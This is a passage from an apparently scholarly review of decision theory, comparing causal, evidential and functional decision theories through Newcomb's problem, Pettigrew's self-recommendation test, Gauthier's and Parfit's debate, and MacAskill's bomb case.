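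Finally, "winning" can mean acting as one already felt a sensible person would. DiGiovanni rejects this reliance on verdicts, and Clifton and DiGiovanni add that it abandons judging acts by their consequences. They conclude that we also need principles we accept because they are compelling in themselves, not because following them brings good results. Their examples are about belief, such as preferring simpler hypotheses. For decisions, one candidate would be the principle that only an act's effects matter.

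Greene's approach doesn't have the first fault, because it gives definite answers that rule out both EDT and CDT. It does rely on the principle that experiments should vary the theory rather than the act, which no experiment supports. Greene acknowledges this and argues for the principle, which is all Clifton and DiGiovanni could ask. But the argument, that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, is philosophical, and someone who rejects it can run the same experiments and vary the acts instead.

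Sjölander asks for a measure that applies equally to every theory, whatever reasoning the theory involves, and rejects the average return of an act, whether evidential or causal, partly because each theory would then be judged by its own standard. But Sjölander's own measure, E(U(d)), is the causal formula with theories in place of acts. An evidentialist could instead propose the average utility of the people who already follow each theory. Suppose the predictor looks only at traits that people are born with, and that those traits also incline them towards one theory or the other. Followers of EDT could then average $900,000 and followers of CDT $101,000, even though making people follow either theory would not change any predictions. CDT wins by Sjölander's measure but loses badly by the evidentialist's, so the two sides still have their original disagreement, now about theories instead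 of boxes.

A two-boxer can accept Sjölander's verdict that a legislator should raise a nation of one-boxers when Δ is large, and still think that taking one box is irrational. The legislator can use the score to decide what to promote. But the score would show which acts are rational only if the rational act were always the one that the best policy produces, which the two-boxer denies.

So Clifton and DiGiovanni seem right that payoffs alone can't show which theory is better. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* similarly argues that we must first say precisely what it means for one theory to be better than another. Payoffs still matter when both sides already agree on what a loss is. The man who buys a box for a dollar expects to lose by the standard he himself will apply once he has paid. That is a more serious problem for his theory than being poorer than a one-boxer, because it doesn't depend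 on anyone else's standard. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a test that takes this further by using each theory's own standard for the scoring.

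## Asking a decision theory which theory to use

One way to judge a decision theory by its own standard is to give someone who follows it a chance to stop. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns that a predictor will scan her brain next week and then set up Newcomb's boxes for her. Before the scan, she can take a pill that would make her a one-boxer. The predictor is right nine times in ten, whether or not someone has taken the pill. If she takes it, she will choose one box and have a 0.9 chance of finding $1 million there. If she doesn't, she will choose both boxes and get a guaranteed $1,000, but have only a 0.1 chance of the million. By the causal formula, taking the pill is therefore worth $900,000 and refusing it is worth $101,000.

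EDT gives these same figures for the choice of boxes, but here they come from ordinary causal reasoning. The pill alters her brain, the scan detects the change, and the predictor fills the box to match. According to CDT, she should take the pill, even if it costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Now suppose the chemist arrives an hour after the scan. The pill can no longer affect the forecast, so according to CDT she should refuse it, and should even pay a small fee to stop anyone from giving it to her secretly. Her desires and her beliefs about how the predictor works are the same as before.

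### The theory a causal decision theorist would design

An agent could redesign her whole way of making decisions instead of just taking a pill that makes her a one-boxer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) works out which design CDT would favour when the agent is a computer program that can rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

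The program will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. Before being copied, the program can rewrite itself to cooperate, and the copy will inherit the change. CDT favours the rewrite because it leads to a score of 2, while leaving the program unchanged leads to a score of 1.

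Suppose the program misses this opportunity and gets another after it has been copied. If q is its credence that the copy will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Rewriting itself to cooperate would now change only one of the two programs, and by the causal formula this would lower its expected score by 1. So the program doesn't rewrite itself. The copy has the same opportunity and makes the same choice, so both defect and score 1 each.

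Causal decision theory evaluates a change made on Friday only by its effects, which can include a brain scan or a copy made on Saturday but not one made on Thursday. An agent who could choose any design for herself on Friday would therefore choose one that takes one box if the predictor's information about her comes from after the change, and both boxes if it comes from before. In Soares and Fallenstein's formulation, she should change herself so that she always does what the causal calculation would have favoured at the moment of the change. This successor theory is often called "son of CDT".

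Whether CDT favours changing how a program decides depends on when the predictor gets his information, not on when he makes his forecast. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a blackmailer who can predict programs perfectly from their source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and a wealthy trading program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that follows CDT pays, and the blackmailer can foresee this. If the program can rewrite itself before he gets its code, CDT favours a rewrite that makes it refuse. The blackmailer then foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

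But suppose he already has the original code when the program gets the chance to rewrite itself, and he hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. He will use the code to work out everything the program will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. According to the causal formula, a rewrite can't affect what he learns from code he already has. If the program is sure that he will release the virus, a rewrite that makes it refuse turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the program could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Yet a program that would have rewritten itself would never have faced the threat, because he would have seen from the original code that it would refuse.

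A causal decision theorist can answer that nothing the program does now will alter the stolen code, which is the same answer she gives about a twin in another room. Anyone who accepts that answer about the twin should probably accept it here. But the case undermines another defence of CDT, that its poor results hardly matter because capable agents will notice the problem and fix themselves. They will fix only the part of the problem that concerns information nobody has gathered yet.

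The cut-off also looks arbitrary. An agent who changes herself on her twentieth birthday will cooperate with a copy made of her the day after and defect against one made the day before, although both resemble her about equally. A causal decision theorist can reply that the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because her change could affect only the later copy.

EDT has the same kind of instability. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a company that a trading program has invested in has a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal, which would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. She asks for $100 million, and explains that she sends this request only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the request arrives, paying is excellent news, because it means there is no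 scandal. So by EDT the program should pay. But over the whole arrangement, a program that pays expects to lose

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

million dollars, while a program that refuses expects to lose only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. Given the chance beforehand, a program that follows EDT should turn itself into one that refuses.

### Pettigrew's test

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a decision theory can't be correct if it sometimes recommends that people stop using it. He calls a theory self-recommending if it permits its own use, and self-undermining if it doesn't.

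In his direct argument, Pettigrew supposes that a self-undermining theory is correct, so the options it classes as impermissible really are impermissible. Using the theory is one of those options. It would then be irrational to make decisions with the correct theory of rational decision, and Pettigrew can't see how that could be so. The obvious exception is a theory too complicated for anyone to apply, which he excludes by assuming that whoever uses a theory will always pick something it permits.

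He also reaches the test by thinking about payoffs. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose someone who follows it can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or a gamble that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She takes the 1. She is then offered another 1 for certain, or a gamble that yields 3 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise. She takes the 1 again and ends up with 2, though the two gambles together would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

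Many philosophers think a loss like this is enough to refute a rule. Pettigrew disagrees, because a rule that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. We need a decision theory to weigh its good performance in some situations against its bad performance in others. Using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew thinks we should use the theory we are evaluating.

Asking a decision theory which theory to use requires a higher-order decision problem. Its options are decision theories or, in later versions, "picking strategies", which specify what to pick from every set of options that might come up. Each state specifies which decision the agent will face, how the world is, and how she would break a tie, since a theory may permit several options. The utility of a strategy in a given state is the utility she would get from the option it picks there.

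A bet on a tennis match shows how the calculation goes. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, imagines an agent who will get the chance to buy a £10 bet on the player Jasmine Paolini at a price she doesn't yet know. Suppose every price from nothing to £10 is equally likely, her credence that Paolini will win is 0.6, and only money matters to her. If she maximises expected utility, she will buy the bet at any price under £6. Now suppose she has to leave instructions for a friend, who will buy at any price below some limit c. On average the instruction earns her

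(6c − c²/2) / 10

pounds. That comes to £1.80 if the limit is £6, and £1.75 if it is either £5 or £7. She does best by telling her friend to decide exactly as she would.

The same holds for expected utility in general. At each price, her rule picks an option that is at least as good as any other by her own credences. No other rule can do better at any price, so none can do better on average across prices. Expected utility theory therefore passes the test, however likely she thinks each decision is.

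### The theories that fail

Most of Pettigrew's targets are theories that depart from expected utility to allow for caution. The best known is by the philosopher Lara Buchak, and Pettigrew first raised the objection against it in a blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022). An agent who follows Buchak's theory values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement on it. She weights each improvement by a function of the probability of getting at least that much, and this function expresses her attitude to risk. If it squares the probabilities, a fair coin toss for 3 units or nothing is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 to her, so she would rather have 1 unit for certain.

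The theory's main attraction is that it permits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Two separate choices depend on a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice, risky | nothing | £5m | £1m |
| Second choice, safe | £1m | £1m | nothing |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | £5m | nothing |

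Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because the two choices differ only in what the 89 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Buchak's theory allows it if, for example, nothing, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent squares her probabilities. In the first choice, the safe option is then worth 1 and the risky one 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

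Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use these preferences to argue against the theory. The agent's stockbroker has an 11 per cent chance of receiving an offer on her behalf. The offer is a choice between £1 million for certain and an investment that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise pays nothing. If no offer arrives, she gets £1 million anyway. If she faced the offer herself, she would value the investment at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and take it. But if she tells the broker to take it, she has a 1 per cent chance of nothing, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and an 89 per cent chance of £1 million. This is the risky option from Allais's first choice, which she rejects. She should therefore tell the broker to take the certain £1 million, so her theory forbids the strategy of choosing as the theory recommends once the offer arrives.

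Pettigrew and colleagues construct a similar case for any theory of risk that permits Allais's pattern, given modest further assumptions. These cases use carefully selected probabilities, so a defender of Buchak could reply that real brokers are never in quite this position. To see how far the problem extends, Pettigrew and colleagues tested agents who will face an unknown choice between two options, using nine credences, a range of attitudes to risk and 25 ways of spreading the probabilities over the possible utilities. In every case they tested, the agent preferred some other strategy to the one she would follow under her own theory. They have no general proof, and the result can't hold in every case, because an agent who is certain which decision she will face always approves of her own choice.

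A defender could also say that the theory was meant only for ordinary choices, not choices between strategies. But the instruction to the broker has the same probabilities and payoffs as an ordinary lottery, so she would have to explain why the theory treats the two differently.

There are also theories for agents who have no exact credences. Such an agent might have a whole range of credences, and under a rule called Γ-maximin, she evaluates each option by the credence in the range that is worst for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion for the man who buys boxes at a dollar each works in much this way. Pettigrew and colleagues test the rule on an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The agent will face one of two choices:

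| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First choice, option B | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second choice, option A | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second choice, option B | £0 | £10 | £10 |

In the first choice, A is worth £3.33 whatever the mixture, and B could be worth as little as £1, so she picks A. In the second, B is worth £6.67, and A could be worth as little as £4.33, so she picks B. If she is equally likely to face either choice, her strategy averages £5 whichever colour comes up, because she gets £10 in one choice and nothing in the other. The opposite strategy averages £6 in every case, so by her own rule she should want somebody else to choose for her.

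In 2023 Pettigrew argued that nearly all the other rules for inexact credences are self-undermining, but the later paper finds that two of the most popular, E-admissibility and maximality, aren't self-undermining in the strong sense. Both permit several options in many decisions, and some ways of choosing among these pass the test. For example, the agent can settle on one credence from her range and use it every time. But if she picks at random from the options her rule permits, her strategy often fails by the rule's own standard. Pettigrew says that if every strategy that fits a theory fails, someone who accepts the theory wouldn't want any of its followers to choose for her, whereas if only some fail, she has to be careful which follower she asks.

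Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Maximin passes, but only because it ranks all theories equally. Whatever theory an agent uses, she might face a decision where every option gives her the lowest possible utility, so all theories have the same worst case and maximin permits all of them, including itself. The theory that everything is permissible also passes. Pettigrew accepts this and uses the test only to eliminate candidates.

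### Why the test leaves causal decision theory undecided

The version of expected utility theory that passes is the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which assumes that states don't depend on acts. Pettigrew in 2023 and the three authors in 2025 both point out that their results need this assumption. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle because the assumption is in doubt in that case.

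The chemist's pill shows where the proof fails. We can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two decisions the agent might face. In each, a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer. If her theory didn't affect how likely each decision was, two-boxing would also come out $1,000 ahead on average. According to the causal formula, her theory has no such effect after the scan, so CDT then recommends itself. Before the scan, her theory does affect the probabilities. The box has a 0.9 probability of being full if she takes the pill and 0.1 if she doesn't, so one-boxing can do better on average even though it gets $1,000 less in each decision.

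Pettigrew and colleagues discuss a pill of this kind and don't count it against CDT. They find a preference for another strategy unsurprising when that strategy causes the agent to face better decisions later. They claim only that the correct theory shouldn't conflict with itself when the agent's strategy has no causal *or evidential* bearing on which decisions she will face or what her options are worth. With that restriction, the test can't distinguish CDT from EDT, because the two theories agree whenever acts and states are independent in both senses.

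Without the restriction, it may eliminate every theory. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew raises the worry that all theories of rational choice are self-undermining once states depend on acts. The case of the researcher with news of a scandal confirms this for EDT.

The direct argument, though, does not rely on independence. If using the correct theory can't be irrational, then CDT is false, because it sometimes recommends taking a pill that would stop her using CDT. A causal decision theorist has to explain why using the correct theory can be irrational.

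### Whether a true theory can be a bad one to use

The usual explanation distinguishes a standard of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, the method people use to choose an act. In ethics, for example, many utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people not to routinely calculate it, because they would be slow and biased and their friends wouldn't trust them. People may meet the standard more often by following simpler rules.

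Part of this doesn't work against Pettigrew, because he assumes that agents can apply their theory without effort or error, so a causal decision theorist can't reply that the calculations are hard. But people's distrust of utilitarians doesn't depend on anyone making mistakes, and in the 1980s Derek Parfit gave an example where calculating perfectly causes the problem. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger stops, and he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. He always does what is best for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Both of them can see that paying her won't benefit him once he is home, so she drives away without him.

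He would be better off if he were someone who kept costly promises. Parfit thought it could be rational to become such a person, even though keeping the promise could still be irrational. He called this "rational irrationality". Another example is the pill in Chappell's story that made Joe ignore Tom's threats.

Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it recommends that people stop believing it. He denied that this would make it false. Suppose Satan works out which theory of rationality is true and makes anyone who believes it suffer. It would then be rational to believe something else, but the theory would still be true. This seems to refute Pettigrew's premise in its unrestricted form. It can be irrational to use the correct theory, even for an agent who applies it perfectly, if using it has bad effects of its own.

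It doesn't rescue Buchak's theory, because nobody punishes the woman with the stockbroker for being cautious. She will face the same offers with the same probabilities whichever strategy she chooses, and she rejects the choices themselves. The causal decision theorist who takes the early pill doesn't object to two-boxing itself. She accepts one-boxing only to get a better chance of a full box. If she could look like a one-boxer in the scan and then take both boxes, she would have a 0.9 chance of $1,001,000, which is even better than what the pill gives her.

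Joyce made this point in 1999 with a conversation between Rachel, a two-boxer, and Irene, who refuses the thousand and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, but that it doesn't follow that she chose badly, because she envies Irene's options, not her choice. This is a good answer to Pettigrew as well as to Irene. But it relies on the fixed contents of the box to separate the options from the choice, and a one-boxer rejects that separation.

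There is also a question about how the agent is supposed to change. Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn used to defend one-boxing, suggests that deciding to change may not be enough. Let the prize for intending at midnight to drink the toxin be worth 100 and the illness cost 10. The possible results are:

| | Intends at midnight | Doesn't intend |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 90 | −10 |
| Doesn't drink | 100 | 0 |

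The next day, not drinking is better by 10, whatever happened at midnight. Kavka concluded that a rational person who foresees this can't form the intention to drink. People form intentions because they see reasons to act, and a reward for intending to drink isn't a reason to drink. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that drinking is part of the best plan available.

If Kavka is right, a clear-headed two-boxer can't become a one-boxer before the scan just by resolving to, because she can see that she will have no reason to keep the resolution. She needs the pill, or something else that works without persuading her. An agent without such means can't abandon CDT, so the clash between using CDT and abandoning it is rarer than it first appears. The agents who profit from CDT's advice are therefore the ones who can tamper with themselves, which is slightly awkward for a theory of rational choice.

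The toxin puzzle also raises a problem for Simon Burgess, who argued in 2004 that Newcomb's problem has two stages with different answers. While the predictor is still gathering information, people should commit to taking one box. Afterwards, anyone who hasn't committed should take both. Burgess thought the first stage mattered more because it determines what happens to nearly all of the money. But a commitment has to hold even when breaking it would earn more money, and Burgess agrees that an uncommitted person should take both boxes at that point.

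Pettigrew and colleagues have a second objection, which concerns this sort of change over time. They argue that a self-undermining theory creates dilemmas because the agent has to choose between what it recommends now and what it would have recommended if she had chosen a strategy in advance. They quote Lewis's comparison, from a different debate, to a consumer magazine that nobody could fully trust again after it rated a rival as a best buy and itself as not acceptable.

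CDT's advice changes because the agent can affect what goes into the box before the scan but not afterwards. People accept many changes of this kind. For example, fixing a roof makes sense before a storm but is pointless during the flood. The woman with the stockbroker has no comparable explanation, because she learns only that the offer has arrived, which is no evidence about whether the investment will pay. She could remove the conflict by changing her credence in the investment anyway, but Pettigrew and colleagues consider that a serious drawback.

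This wouldn't satisfy Soares and Fallenstein, who think an agent whose preferences stay the same shouldn't aim at one thing on Monday and another on Friday. They describe CDT's target as drifting, but whether it drifts depends on how we describe it. The target stays fixed if the agent is aiming for the best consequences of whatever she can still affect, but it moves as soon as Monday is over if she is aiming for the best policy as seen from Monday. A causal decision theorist accepts the first description, and Soares and Fallenstein need a reason besides the money for her to accept the second.

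### What to do and what to build

The difference between the rational act and the best disposition also matters to people who design artificial agents. Most philosophers who defend CDT offer it as a standard for acts. Designers more often ask what kind of agent it is rational to create, and they may use "CDT" to mean a program that calculates causal expected utilities and acts on them.

Someone can accept CDT as the standard for deciding how to write a program without wanting the program itself to use CDT. Suppose a programmer is writing a program that will face Newcomb's predictor, who will read its code first. Writing it to take one box has excellent consequences, so by CDT she should do that. If her program will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, by CDT she should write it to cooperate. But if she can edit only one of the two programs after the copy is made, by CDT she should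 rewrite that one to defect, as Soares and Fallenstein note.

So a two-boxer and a one-boxer could agree to build a machine that takes one box and disagree only about whether the machine acts rationally when it does. That can make the dispute seem pointless, and some people conclude that the only question worth asking is what to build.

Replacing the question of how to act with the question of what to design doesn't avoid the dispute, because building something is also an act, and CDT and EDT can still disagree about what to build. Suppose two programmers who trained together and think very much alike are each writing a program to represent her in a prisoner's dilemma against the other's program, with the same scores as before. Neither can see or affect the other's work. Under CDT, each should write a program that defects, since that gains a point whatever the other programmer does. Under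 EDT, if c is her credence that they will write the same kind of program, cooperation is worth 2c and defection is worth c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c, so she should write a program that cooperates if c is above 0.75.

The standard also applies when nobody had a chance to plan. A person who first hears of the boxes after the scan needs to know what to do now, and telling her what kind of person she should have become doesn't help. The philosopher Fullhart argues that a self-defeating theory, one whose followers end up with avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theory's own standard, can still be consistent, guide people's actions and serve as a standard for criticising them. That seems right about CDT. By its standard, it is an expensive mistake to skip the pill after learning of the scan in time, and also to leave $1,000 behind when doing so can't bring any benefit.

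Still, most people would like a theory of rationality to meet two conditions. It shouldn't recommend an act that the agent knows will make things worse, and it shouldn't recommend becoming someone who breaks the theory's rules. The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows that no sensible theory can always meet both. Once an agent sees the million, she knows that she will gain nothing by leaving the thousand. But if her theory recommends taking both boxes, a good predictor will usually leave the million out. If she is offered a pill before the scan that would make her someone who leaves the thousand, both CDT and EDT recommend taking it.

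Parfit's example of Satan suggests that the self-recommendation condition is the weaker of the two, at least as a guide to which theory is true. Theories that give up the other condition, such as functional decision theory and the proposals of Gauthier and Christopher Meacham, evaluate the agent's policy or procedure first and require her to leave the thousand she can see.

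## Theories that evaluate the procedure before the act

Parfit's story of a stranded driver shows why someone might want such a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version of it with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

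By CDT, she should keep the money once she reaches the city. EDT gives the same advice, because she already knows that she is safe and paying can't be good news about that. If she can foresee this in the desert, the driver will almost certainly leave her there. The average results are:

someone who would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

someone who would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

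It is better to be someone who would pay even if the driver is a poor judge, as long as she is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

Policy-level theories rank dispositions, plans or decision procedures by how well an agent would do with each, and count an act as rational if it comes from the best one. On these theories, it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay once he reaches the city, because the best disposition leads him to pay. A causal decision theorist can accept the ranking, but she denies that it makes paying rational once the hitchhiker is safe.

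### Dispositions, plans and strategies

Gauthier originally ranked dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interested people should become "constrained maximisers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements with others they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. He thought people were translucent, meaning that others can often see what they really intend. Others therefore exclude likely cheats from beneficial agreements, so trustworthy people do better. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to act as a trustworthy person would.

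Gauthier later put more weight on whole courses of action. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts a story of Hume's about two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. The first farmer's crops will be ready in a week and her neighbour's in two weeks. She is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about her neighbour, so once he has helped her, she has nothing to gain by helping him. If that settles what she has most reason to do, they both know it in advance. She can't sincerely assure him that she will return his help, and he can spot an insincere assurance, so each harvests alone.

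Gauthier thinks she has misjudged her reasons. The best course she can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. She would do even better by giving one and breaking it, but she can't choose to do both, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. So she should help when the time comes, because helping is part of the best course she could have chosen. One could object that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in her position, just as it might be for a bad liar. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit her in that way. A rational person can still do any of the acts open to her, and her reasons are supposed to pick out the best.

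In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent adopts the best plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to abandon it. If the hitchhiker resolved in the desert to pay, she pays. The theory gives less guidance to someone who never made a plan, such as a person who first hears about Newcomb's boxes when she is standing in front of them.

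Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes a theory that doesn't require an earlier plan or willpower. He begins with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does with the others, taking any given piece gains her a little and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. By both CDT and EDT, she should therefore take every piece, which leaves her with −9.

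Arntzenius and his colleagues don't blame standard decision theory, because Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that this only means she would be fine in a different situation. It would be a fair excuse if every theory led her to disaster, but a theory can tell her to do what she *would have* bound herself to do. He calls this cohesive decision theory, and it scores strategies by

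CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here S is a strategy that specifies an act for every decision she might face, and w is a possible world. The term iu(w) is her initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so there are two versions of the theory. In both, she does what the best strategy specifies for the decision she faces.

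Her evidence still matters, because a strategy can specify different acts for different evidence, but she doesn't use it to rerank the strategies. People have asked Meacham why an agent should defer to her initial credences. He answers that we are justified in accepting the theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. DiGiovanni thinks verdicts can't provide this kind of support.

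Some of the advice from Meacham's theory is hard to accept. He mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so by his theory she should go. The causal version of the theory also doesn't always recommend one-boxing. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no commitment she could have made would have affected it, so she should take both boxes.

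### How functional decision theory calculates

In functional decision theory (FDT), it doesn't matter whether the prediction came before or after the agent could have committed herself. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. They say she should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

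To answer, she supposes that the function returns a particular act, given what she has observed. She then changes everything that depends on that output, which includes her own behaviour and also any copy or accurate prediction of her. She leaves everything else as it was, works out the expected utility, and repeats this for each of the other acts. If x is what she has observed and V is the utility of the outcome, CDT and FDT score an act a by

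CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

As MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams showed, CDT intervenes on the act, while FDT intervenes on the procedure behind it. The agent uses the observation x to rule out possibilities in the CDT formula, but in the FDT formula x only identifies which of the function's outputs she is setting.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one displays 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although no signal passes between them. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It can also hold between different kinds of systems. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives the example of a person who correctly predicts a calculator's answer, and who depends on the addition function just as the calculator does.

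By FDT, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor works out what she will do. She should still smoke in the smoking lesion, since the gene causes cancer without predicting her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by pointing out that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, since that wouldn't make her healthier.

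With transparent boxes, FDT disagrees with both of its rivals. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and that the agent sees the million. By CDT and EDT she simply compares what she can see. By FDT she compares two outputs for the input "I see the million", assuming that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

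both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

| | Take only the million | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Value by CDT and by EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Value by FDT | $990,010 | $11,000 |

So under FDT she leaves the thousand. The second calculation gives a weight of 0.99 to her seeing an empty box, although she is looking at a full one.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem again, with a full box in place of the rescue and the visible thousand in place of the payment. They think people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told, though they admit that gratitude may be part of it. Gratitude would weaken the comparison. If people think the hitchhiker should pay because the driver saved her life, their judgment is moral and doesn't support leaving the thousand in its box.

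They also argue that it is rational to act as one would have precommitted to act, and that information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. An evidentialist would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, but someone who follows FDT would not need one. Their main argument is that people who follow FDT get more of what they want. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted it, so it would be strange if another theory were correct.

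### From a good disposition to a rational act

Parfit answered Gauthier with the idea of rational irrationality, and the story of Joe and his pill comes from their long argument. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim sensibly becomes someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut.

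Gauthier at first said that it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die. He later decided that people needn't stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition has been good for the victim on balance, because it saved his life some time ago. In this version, a rescue party has just landed, and the victim will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse and let himself be blown up.

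Gauthier could retreat further and require the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. That would save the man with the coconut, but it would also let the farmer off her promise. Being trustworthy helped her while she was making the agreement, but once her neighbour has harvested her crops, it only means more work for her. The hitchhiker would likewise be let off his promise once he reached the city. Gauthier needs a rule that requires people to keep burdensome promises without requiring them to carry out disastrous policies, and Parfit seems right that none of these versions does both.

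Parfit also uses an example from Schelling. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who recognises the drug, sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does him no good, since the robber is already convinced. But it results from the best disposition he could have had, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and most readers will probably agree.

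Gauthier argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest implies that people should adopt his own theory, because they would do better if they believed it. Shelly Kagan noticed that this can't show Gauthier's theory is true. The two theories are incompatible, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what to believe are not evidence for Gauthier's. Similarly, the argument about the farmers shows that the farmer would be better off if she regarded the assurance as a decisive reason, but not that the assurance is one.

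FDT avoids the problem of the drugged man more easily than Gauthier does, because it assesses a decision procedure's output and doesn't count every side effect of a useful condition as rational. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment assumes that an act is rational if the agent would have wanted to bind herself to it. Parfit rejects that step, so they need another reason to accept it.

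### The bomb in the left box

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a much harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a live bomb in it and will burn slowly to death if she chooses that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying it had predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what she does.

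According to FDT, she should take Left. If her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would have been no bomb. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, an agent who takes Left loses D/10²⁴ dollars on average, and an agent who takes Right loses $100. Left is therefore better on average unless D is more than 10²⁶. According to CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

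MacAskill thinks any decision theory should meet a condition he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state she is in and of what each act will bring should do what is best for her. Leaving a visible thousand dollars already violates this condition, but the violation is much harder to accept in the bomb case.

In the comments, Abram Demski defends taking Left using updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which the agent ranks policies by the credences she had before she observed anything. Taking Left is the best policy by those credences. Demski adds that the story includes other ways things could have gone, and that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. Nearly everyone who would take Left finds no bomb there. On this view, the agent who sees one is like a gambler who has lost an excellent bet, and the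 loss doesn't show that she bet badly.

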